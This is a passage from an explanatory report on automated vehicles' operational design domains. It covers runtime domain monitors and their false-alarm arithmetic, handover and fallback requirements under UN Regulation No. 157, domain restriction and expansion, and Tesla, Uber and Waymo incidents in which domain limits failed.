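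Cheng and colleagues try to fill such gaps by using the monitor's mistakes to choose which simulations to run next, then adding the new recordings to its training data. This finds weaknesses within the simulated scenarios, but a simulator without umbrellas will never produce that failure.

### One check of each kind on the same runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the three approaches on one task, finding the runway in images taken during landing with a learned detector. The paper calls an error-predicting monitor an "out-of-model-scope" monitor because it looks for inputs on which the monitored model fails, whether or not they resemble the training data.

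The researchers trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on synthetic images from a public dataset. Only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images satisfied the ODD, and they discarded the rest. They then tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the ODD. The three monitors worked as follows:

- The attribute monitor checked six numbers against fixed ranges, including a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10° either way.
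- The out-of-distribution detector used the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, with a scoring rule like the one above.
- The error-predicting monitor recorded the values in the detector's last internal layer whenever the detector was right during training, and enclosed those values in a set of boxes. It rejected later detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

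The attribute monitor and the out-of-distribution detector can run before the runway detector, but the error-predicting monitor needs the runway detector's output. The researchers therefore ran the three monitors in series.

They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. For image *k*, let *w*ₖ be 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *m*ₖ be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. Over *n* images, the three measures are:

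- safety gain, the share of images that are errors and rejected: (1/*n*) Σ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ
- residual hazard, the share that are errors and accepted: (1/*n*) Σ *w*ₖ(1 − *m*ₖ)
- availability cost, the share that are correct but rejected: (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *w*ₖ)*m*ₖ

The last column below follows from the published figures. It gives the share of rejected images on which the detector was in fact wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
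|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Attribute | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error-predicting | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Attribute and error-predicting | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and their combined safety gain was close to the sum of their individual gains. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

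The detector was wrong on 20% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The last column shows that the attribute monitor and the out-of-distribution detector did hardly better. With all three monitors running, the system rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on those it kept.

The attribute monitor had exact position data, so every image it rejected was outside the stated ranges. Its needless rejections occurred because the detector did almost as well outside those ranges (right on 78% of images) as inside (80%). In this experiment the stated domain was a poor guide to the validity envelope, and improving the monitor could not have changed that.

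The researchers then degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness, at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the attribute monitor could not detect the degradation. The written ODD excludes fog, but the dataset had no weather records, and the monitor could check only position and angles.

Here the out-of-distribution detector was much more useful. It caught every error in the brightest images, where the runway detector failed 61% of the time. It also caught nearly all the errors in the densest fog, but only by rejecting 95% of the images, although the runway detector was right on 71% of them. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the runway detector failed on 39% of the images, and the out-of-distribution detector caught about one in six of those failures. The out-of-distribution detector uses brightness and three similar properties, so it works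 only when a disturbance changes those properties.

### Adding up partial evidence

All of these monitors give a yes-or-no answer. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) instead calculate how much confidence the current conditions justify. Their example is a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its possible causes back to conditions such as fog, low light and speed. They represent these causes as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it.

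While the car drives, the software enters the conditions it observes, *e*, and calculates the probability of the event of interest, *q*:

P(*q* | *e*) = P(*q*, *e*) / P(*e*)

Other parts of the network cover the quality of the training data, the adequacy of testing, and the model's uncertainty. The software estimates this uncertainty by running the model repeatedly on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measuring how much the answers vary.

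The corner of light rain and low sun, where the shuttle's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, shows why this could help. Suppose the sun is low and the sensors put the chance of rain at 30%. The expected miss rate is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 3.1%,

six times the shuttle's 0.5% limit. An attribute monitor would allow the shuttle to continue, because light rain and a low sun were each inside the extended ODD. The network can raise the alarm before anyone is sure that it is raining, provided that someone has already measured the miss rate in the corner and entered it in the table.

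Those tables are the weak point. Experts write the first version, and simulations can refine it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator with changing weather but did not report how many hazards it caught or how often it raised false alarms. They also used simulation records to refine the limits of the ODD, but the published rules conflict. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. In those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day would be classed as both inside and outside the domain.

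### Why most alarms may be false

An apparently accurate monitor can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one check in 10,000 happens during a true exit. The monitor catches 95% of exits and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks. In a million checks there are then:

- 100 checks during an exit, of which the monitor catches 95
- 999,900 other checks, which produce 49,995 false alarms

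Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of checks that fall in an exit, *s* the share of exits caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(exit | alarm) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half of the alarms to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. That requires *f* = 0.95 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about one false alarm in 10,500 checks. A shuttle that checks once a second for twelve hours makes 43,200 checks a day. It would get 2,160 false alarms a day at a 5% rate, or one every 20 seconds, compared with about four a day at one in 10,500.

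A rain gauge or surface sensor might achieve that, because dry and soaked roads give very different readings. An out-of-distribution detector with a threshold of 1% can't, because it flags at least 1% of inputs that are just like the training data, which is about a hundred times too many.

The collision predictor shows the effect of the base rate in practice. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In motorway scenarios, 3.8% of the moments tested came within three seconds of a collision. The monitor flagged 48.9% of them, and 21.7% of its alarms were right. At a junction, where 15.3% of the moments were unsafe, 71.1% of its alarms were right. Much of that difference comes from the base rate. If 15.3% of the motorway moments had been unsafe and the monitor's error rates there had stayed the same,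 56% of its alarms would have been right. If only one in 10,000 moments had been unsafe, about 0.07% of its alarms would have been right.

The published results also imply that the false-alarm rate on the motorway was about 7%, not the target of 5%. The researchers had chosen the threshold on one set of recordings and applied it to another. A monitor's threshold is also valid only under certain conditions, and a modest change in those conditions can move the false-alarm rate far from its target.

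Requiring several alarms in a row works only if the false alarms are independent of each other. If they are, each alarm in the first example multiplies the odds of a true exit by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and after four alarms they are about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next.

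The motorway test shows that requiring repeated alarms can do little to prevent false ones. Of 75 simulated drives, 25 ended in a collision. The monitor raised at least one alarm in all 25, but also in 42 of the 50 drives without a collision. When the researchers required three consecutive alarms, 39 of those 50 drives still had a false alarm. If the alarms had been independent of one another, only about seven drives would have had one.

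On the motorway, the monitor's median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, which is long enough to brake. But a monitor that raises alarms in most safe drives will often have raised one before a collision as well. The junction results are more convincing. The monitor warned of 98 of 99 collisions, with a median of 2.8 seconds to spare, compared with 1.1 seconds for a simpler rule based on the time left before impact.

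Context helps more than repeating the check. Suppose weather radar shows a shower near the shuttle's route, and in such weather the shuttle is outside its domain in one check out of ten. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, 68% of the monitor's alarms are then correct. The developer can use a sensitive threshold when rain is likely and a stricter one under a clear sky, as long as the forecast is reliable and does not come from the sensor that raised the alarm.

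### When the monitor shares the system's blind spots

Many monitors depend on the equipment they are meant to check. Suppose the shuttle's developer saves money by estimating visibility with a learned classifier that uses the main camera. Drops on the lens blur the image, and the pedestrian detector begins to miss people. If the classifier was not trained on such images, it may still report good visibility, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

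If the detector and the monitor each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, such as a wet lens, both fail together about 1 time in 900. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would then underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about eleven.

In the runway experiment, for example, the error-predicting monitor used values from inside the runway detector. As Dario and colleagues added more noise to the images, the detector's error rate rose from 32% to 82%, but the monitor rejected 15% of the images at the lowest noise level and 13% at the highest. It had nearly stopped responding to errors because the noise had corrupted the values it relied on. The out-of-distribution detector, which used only the image, rejected nearly all of the noisy images at every level.

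The most direct remedy is a different sensor. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, compare a model that uses a camera with one that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a car park, they stuck a poster of a car to a box and put the box on the road. The camera model reported a truck, and the LiDAR model reported no vehicle. Once the test car was close enough for the box to matter, the monitor registered the disagreement and stopped the car. The same comparison might have caught the error when another detector labelled the mural as a bus.

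When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but finding out which by majority vote requires at least three models. Two learned models can also make the same mistake in a situation neither was trained on. Aslam and colleagues therefore propose a backup without machine learning, which groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, using cylinders for pedestrians. This backup has gaps too, since a person lying on the road may not fit the cylinder. The team tried each monitor separately in staged scenes, reported no error rates, and had not yet tested the switch to the backup.

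They did use a person lying on the road to test another monitor, which checks camera images alone for scenes unlike the training data. At first the monitor flagged the scene, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model with a recording of the scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm, and the model recognised the person. Both changes are necessary, because if retraining had stopped the alarm without teaching the model to recognise the person, the car would have been less safe than before.

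A map provides another source of information. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, compares the lane markings and landmarks that a vehicle detects with those on a high-definition map. If the map shows a lane line and the camera detects none, either the line has worn away or the camera is failing to detect it, and either may put the vehicle outside its ODD. But the comparison works only if the map is current and the vehicle's position is accurate. If the vehicle locates itself with the same camera, a single camera problem can again affect both the detected markings and the position used to look them up on the map.

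Weather services are independent of everything on the vehicle, and Torens and colleagues suggest relying on them where onboard sensors can't judge how heavy the rain is. But they are less precise, because a weather station across town may be dry while the hospital entrance is flooded. A broken data link also cuts off the feed. The shuttle needs both the radar, which warns of the shower, and the surface sensor, which detects water from a burst main that no forecast would include.

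A human dispatcher can combine such sources and notice things that nobody listed. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, remote operators see the vehicle's camera and LiDAR data and can change its settings or stop it. But a dispatcher who sees the road only through the vehicle's blurred camera has the same blind spot as the vehicle. A roadside camera, the weather radar or a call from a bus driver would give the dispatcher independent information. The dispatcher also needs time to use it, and at the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, someone supervising ten shuttles would receive a false alarm every two seconds.

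## What to do at the edge of the domain

A domain monitor only raises an alarm, so the developer must decide in advance what the vehicle does next. ISO's 2022 draft lists three responses to an imminent exit from the domain. The system can ask a person to take over, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or switch to a degraded mode, in which it keeps driving with reduced performance.

Handover, the Level 3 response, lets the journey continue, because a person can often drive where the system can't, but that person must be awake and have time to react. The Level 4 response, reaching a minimal risk condition, works even when the vehicle is empty, but someone then has to deal with the stopped vehicle. A degraded mode lets the system keep driving without waiting for a person to take over, but the developer has to show that the system is safe in that mode too. A vehicle can also combine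 the responses by slowing down, asking the driver to take over, and stopping if nobody does.

### Why a handover needs 460 metres

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. For a speed *v*, a waiting time *T* and a braking rate *a*, the car covers

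*vT* + *v*² / 2*a*.

At 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), an automated vehicle travels 306 m in ten seconds and another 156 m while braking to a stop at 3 m/s². To stop before the edge of its domain, it has to identify that edge about 460 m ahead.

Braking harder shortens the total distance only slightly. At 4 m/s², the regulation's target maximum for an ordinary stopping manoeuvre, the total is still 422 m. Slowing down during the ten seconds helps more, and the regulation allows it. If the car slows from 110 to 80 km/h at 1 m/s² while it waits, then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 340 m.

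For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make its request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the event, which may be too late to stop before reaching it. At 110 km/h the regulation requires a forward detection range of only 110 m. That is enough to stop for an obstacle by braking at 5 m/s², but not enough for a handover. A car that first detects a stretch without lane markings at 110 m will reach it in 3.6 seconds. If the driver never responds, the car stops about 350 m beyond the point where the markings end.

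Whether the car can foresee an exit therefore depends mostly on information from beyond its sensors:

| Exit | Source of warning | 460 m ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the motorway | Map | Yes |
| Sunset | Clock | Yes |
| Rain front | Weather radar | Usually |
| Roadworks | Traffic service | Only if someone has reported them |
| Worn lane markings | Reports from other vehicles | Only if another vehicle has passed |
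| Local fog bank | Roadside sensor, or the car's own camera | Rarely |
| Flash ice, a load falling from a lorry, sensor failure | None | No |

For exits in the lower rows, the developer can reduce the speed, keep the car off roads where such exits are common, or make sure the system can cope long enough to hand over or stop. Reducing the speed to 60 km/h shortens the distance to 213 m. This is much less of a problem for the driverless shuttle, because it doesn't wait for a human to take over and can stop from 20 km/h in about 6 m, even at the gentle 2.4 m/s² that suits standing passengers.

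The driver may also not be ready after ten seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to check throughout the journey for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. After a takeover request, the car must turn off films and other distractions on its displays and strengthen the warning within four seconds. A driver who takes hold of the wheel gains control only once the car has confirmed that they are paying attention.

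### Shrinking the domain after a fault

A loss of capability can also put a vehicle outside its domain, even if its surroundings stay the same. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes that software keep a copy of the ODD and adjust it to what the vehicle can currently do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a related 2018 paper by Colwell and others, in which a sensor failure shortens the detection range. The vehicle may continue, but only in part of its original domain.

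Let *N(c)* be the capabilities that the vehicle needs in conditions *c*, and *K* the capabilities that still work. The restricted domain is

*S*ₖ = { *c* ∈ *S* : *N(c)* ⊆ *K* }.

The monitor compares the current conditions with *S*ₖ instead of the full stated domain *S*. If the conditions are still inside *S*ₖ, the vehicle keeps driving. Otherwise, the fault itself has caused a domain exit, and the vehicle needs a fallback.

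Many faults weaken a capability without removing it. A vehicle with detection range *R* and reaction time ρ can stop in time if

*v*ρ + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ *R*.

If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is close to the sensor range the regulation requires, which is 150 m at 130 km/h and 60 m at 80 km/h. A car whose range drops from 150 to 60 m would therefore have to slow from 130 to 80 km/h. If the road is also slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is about 63 km/h. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles at the boundaries*, Guo trained a controller by reinforcement learning to adjust speed continuously in this way, and reports better safety margins and efficiency in experiments.

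A car doing 63 km/h on a fast motorway endangers the traffic behind it, no matter how well its sensors work. The restricted domain may therefore allow the car only to continue to the next exit. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* makes a similar point about an airport shuttle that loses its front LiDAR. An analyst can't judge how serious the loss is without knowing which junctions, crossings and people the shuttle will encounter.

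*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities a vehicle needs to keep driving after a fault from the smaller set it needs to come to a stop. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines whether the limits should differ between driving scenarios when sensors degrade. In its tests of a driving model that works from images and language, the errors in the planned path fell into distinct bands. If other models behave this way, a slightly dirtier camera could make the errors much larger, and a limit that tightens smoothly as sensor quality falls would be unsafe.

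The main difficulty is the amount of evidence required. Ten components that can each work or fail have 1,024 combined states, each with its own restricted domain. Deriving these domains from a list of required capabilities saves the developer from writing them by hand, but someone still has to show that the list is right. Colwell built a working version for a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo, which shows that the software is feasible but not that such a list can be complete.

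### Widening what is permitted in good conditions

A developer can also begin with strict limits and relax them when conditions are good. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and give each its own limits. Their main example is the gap that a car needs behind another car travelling at the same speed:

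*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*² / 2*B*

Here *a* is how hard the following car may be accelerating before it reacts, *b* the weakest braking it can rely on, and *B* the strongest braking of the car in front. (The formula compares only where the cars come to rest. Koopman and his co-authors found that it can miss a collision on the way there if the car behind has the better brakes, and added a correction.)

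Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h and the one in front brakes at 1 g. If the following car accelerates at 0.3 g during a half-second reaction time and then brakes at 0.6 g, it needs a gap of 41 m. On ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g of braking, it needs 695 m. A car with one rule for its whole domain would have to keep the 695 m gap even on a dry summer day.

Within each micro-ODD, a narrow set of conditions inside the domain, the developer can prove that the following distance is long enough. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right micro-ODD, because a car that mistakes ice for dry asphalt will follow far too closely. *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety*, a patent application (Koopman, 2021), therefore describes a vehicle that is safe everywhere in its domain by default and gains extra freedom only when it recognises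 known conditions. This design handles missing information well, because the vehicle loses its permission to follow closely if the road sensor fails. A vehicle with permissive defaults would have to detect the danger before it became cautious.

Changing from one set of limits to another takes time. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, considers a car following at a safe distance when rain begins. In the example above, if the rain cuts the car's braking from 0.6 to 0.4 g, the gap it needs grows from 41 to 70 m. If the car drops back at 2 m/s, it will be too close for roughly 15 seconds. Fraunhofer's researchers set thresholds for the car's remaining braking and for the time it needs to become safe again, and use them to decide whether it should drive on or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Koopman and his co-authors prefer to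 switch limits early where possible, for example by slowing before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

### When a stop is not safe

A minimal risk condition is the least dangerous state available, which may still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a private car might stop itself, from power failure to flash ice, and examined what could happen afterwards. A car is usually safer on the hard shoulder of a motorway than in a traffic lane. But moving it there is also risky, since a remote operator may lose the connection halfway or a damaged car may swerve. A car that stopped because of rain may be safer staying on the shoulder than rejoining fast traffic, even after the rain has passed.

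Kröger and Brettin developed their scenarios in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and their risk levels are only illustrative. They identify decisions that current rules leave open, but can't show how often each one will arise. They also cite a proposal to judge stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. If a thousand cars each stop ten times a year for half an hour, they are stopped for 5,000 hours a year in total. Halving the number of stops or their length halves that exposure, even if the cars stop in the same places.

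A system must be able to reach its fallback using whatever still works. For this reason, Regulation No. 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its stopping manoeuvre, which lets it reach a hard shoulder. Where the car would stop also matters. A 2 km tunnel without a shoulder takes 90 seconds to drive through at 80 km/h, so a car should enter only if it is expected to stay in its domain that long or could still drive out of the tunnel after leaving its domain.

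Once stopped, the vehicle must be able to stay there safely. On a 10% slope, its tyres need a friction coefficient of about 0.1 to keep it from sliding, and ice may provide only half of that. A vehicle that stops on an icy hill can therefore slide backwards into the one behind. A lane that is quiet when the vehicle stops may also fill with fast traffic ten minutes later.

The hardest requirement is that the fallback must also work outside the domain, because the vehicle may already have left the domain when the fallback starts. The shuttle's emergency stop has to work on a wet road, although the shuttle's ODD allows only dry ones. If *F* is the set of conditions in which the fallback works, *F* has to include all of *S* and every condition the vehicle may pass through between leaving the domain and stopping.

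Brettin and colleagues show how a remote operator can hide a gap in *F*. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and an operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has only its own system, which was never meant for roadworks, so nobody knows whether it can stop safely there. Braking in a straight line is not reliably safe. When several of the same researchers simulated it with a human driver following, they judged the risk of a rear-end collision too high.

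Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without a connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that combining automated and remote driving expands the operational design domain. Both can be right, but the domain can expand only to conditions in which the dedicated system works. Brettin and colleagues leave the design of that system open, and it may be hard to build because it has to handle the same conditions that the main system could not.

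The same reasoning can make the domain smaller. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding places where a car could drive but could not stop without unacceptable risk. For the shuttle, one such place might be the lane in front of the hospital's ambulance entrance. Excluding the lane would end the service, so the developer could instead let the shuttle enter it only when the road beyond is clear.

### Adding a city, a road or a winter

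Operators also change the domain on purpose. ISO's draft expects the ODD to grow or shrink step by step during development, and each step reopens part of the safety case. For the shuttle, the main changes would be:

| Change | What is new | What the developer has to argue again |
|---|---|---|
| A second city | Streets, signs, local driving habits | The ODD fits the route, and the shuttle drives and stops safely there |
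| A road with a 50 km/h limit | Higher speeds and faster traffic | Everything that depends on distance, including detection, braking and stopping places |
| Winter service | Snow, ice, road salt on the sensors | Driving, detection of exits, and the fallback |

Moving the shuttle to a faster type of road might alter only one line of the ODD, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 50 km/h the shuttle needs 6.25 times the distance it needs at 20 km/h. Waymo's move onto freeways was a change of this kind.

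New conditions also combine with all the old ones. In the earlier example of an ODD with twelve attributes at four levels each, adding snow as a fifth level of one attribute creates 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, new combinations. Pairwise testing would need only four more tests. If the developer retrains the model on winter images, it also needs to repeat the summer tests.

Testers should start with the fallback. Before the shuttle carries passengers in snow, they should show that it can stop and stay put on ice, because it will have to do so whenever something else fails in winter. Koopman and colleagues suggest starting at less than 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then permitting higher speeds in particular micro-ODDs as evidence accumulates. Below 20 km/h, the vehicle stops quickly and a collision with a pedestrian is less likely to be fatal.

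Change management puts these steps in order and records them. In the procedure Brettin and colleagues describe for remotely driven cars, the company surveys a new region, predicts where the connection will fail, and checks that the connection, the vehicle and the operators are ready before it opens the region. If monitoring later detects a change, the vehicle enters a minimal risk state until someone has assessed the change.

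Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification to an approved type. The authority may require further tests, demand a new approval, or treat the modification as a revision if it is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects. An identification number shows which approved software a car is running. The car must record each handover request and whether the cause was a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure. An operator who compares these records before and after expanding the domain can see whether the new conditions cause more exits from it than assumed in the safety case.

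Operators need a faster procedure for removing conditions than for adding them. If the shuttle slides three times in its first week of winter service, the operator should be able to remove snow from the ODD that evening. But the shuttle will then leave its domain whenever snow starts during a trip, so it still needs the winter fallback.

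## How domain limits have failed on public roads

Once a system is in service, a limit on its domain can fail in three ways. The condition may be *unstated*, meaning the ODD doesn't mention it and nobody designed the system for it. It may be *stated but undetected*, meaning the ODD excludes it but neither the vehicle nor a supervisor notices when it occurs. Or the vehicle may detect the condition and handle it badly. These failures need different repairs, since rewriting the ODD won't help a car that can't recognise a closed lane, nor will a better camera help one that recognises a flood and drives in.

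Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. They need the text of the ODD to check whether it stated the condition, and the vehicle's logs to check whether the system failed to detect the condition or detected it and handled it badly. Companies rarely publish either, so several of the cases here remain unresolved.

### Tesla Autopilot and the Tempe crash

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2017 that Tesla's design had let the driver use Autopilot on a road it was not intended for. The owner's manual described the intended roads, but the software did not prevent its use elsewhere. The board, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked Tesla and five other car makers to add safeguards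 restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

In March 2019 another driver died when a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the board's investigators that operational design domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

Tesla's reply is consistent with J3016, which doesn't require Level 2 features to check their own ODD. But it is a weak safety argument because it leaves only the driver to monitor the domain, and a driver who relies on the system is likely to stop paying attention. In both crashes the limit was stated, but no part of the car checked for it. The check would have been fairly easy to build, because a map can show what type of road a car is on.

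In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This was in effect an unstated limit on the system's domain, and the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, did not compensate for it.

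### A flood that the car detected

A driverless car has to check for itself whether it can handle the conditions it meets. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Waymo defined the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow down for such water without stopping, so the fault lay in how the car responded to a condition it had detected.

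Waymo restricted its service the same day, decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, and filed the report on 6 May. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it carries out a recall by changing the cars' software, or the rules for where and when they may drive, rather than by sending them to a garage.

In this case Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation". The narrower scope excludes additional conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. An operator can check such a limit before a trip begins, as Connected Places Catapult expects of a reasonable ODD. The limit is also much broader than the hazard, since many of the roads it closes to the cars on a stormy afternoon will be passable.

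By restricting when and where the car could drive, the interim remedy lowered the chance of meeting deep water on a trip, but not the chance of harm when that happened. A car that met deep water at a time or place the restriction did not cover would still slow down without stopping. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy.

### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In the spring of 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. Waymo described the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

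The first six entries into construction zones were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed, and Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs. The construction was on the road agency's schedule, so these closures were the easiest kind to learn about in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and operations identified closures.

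On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company did not say which explanation applied to which car, so it is unclear whether each car failed to detect the zone or detected it and responded badly.

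Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

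This remedy addressed both possible causes. Slowing down for a possible hazard also gave some protection when the car recognized the hazard late, although a car that detected no sign of a hazard would not slow down.

### Back on the freeway for three months

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and that every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June. Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. The dates are compatible if the cars first returned without paying passengers, but Waymo did not specify whether they did in its report to the agency.

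On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a *traffic break*, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

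The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement on 17 November, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones", despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

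On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a remedy for it. The other concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and Waymo had completed a software update for it on 6 November.

These November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes this figure from the recall documents, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives the same number. Some press reports instead give 3,871, which is the total from the June recall. That recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles, whereas the November recalls also cover the sixth generation.

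Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, two days before the DMV acted. The spring entries bring the total to at least 24.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's explanation | How the limit failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Undetected |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars put other hazards first, did not recognise the zone, or both | Undetected or badly handled |
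| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | "Unusual circumstances", in Reuters' summary | Not settled |
| 9 November | 3 | The same | Not settled |

The entries came in clusters. If the eight autumn incidents include the three near Burlingame, 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one will probably mislead others until someone intervenes, whereas human drivers differ and one driver's mistake at a badly marked closure is weak evidence that the next driver will make it. Clustering also weakens any estimate that treats failures as independent, including the mileage bounds used in safety cases. But an operator who learns of the first entry within minutes can keep the rest of the fleet away from that place.

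The June remedy did not solve the problem, which was the DMV's main complaint. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the remedy, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. These counts don't rule out some effect, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of closures the cars drove past may have been very different.

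### Police officers and school buses

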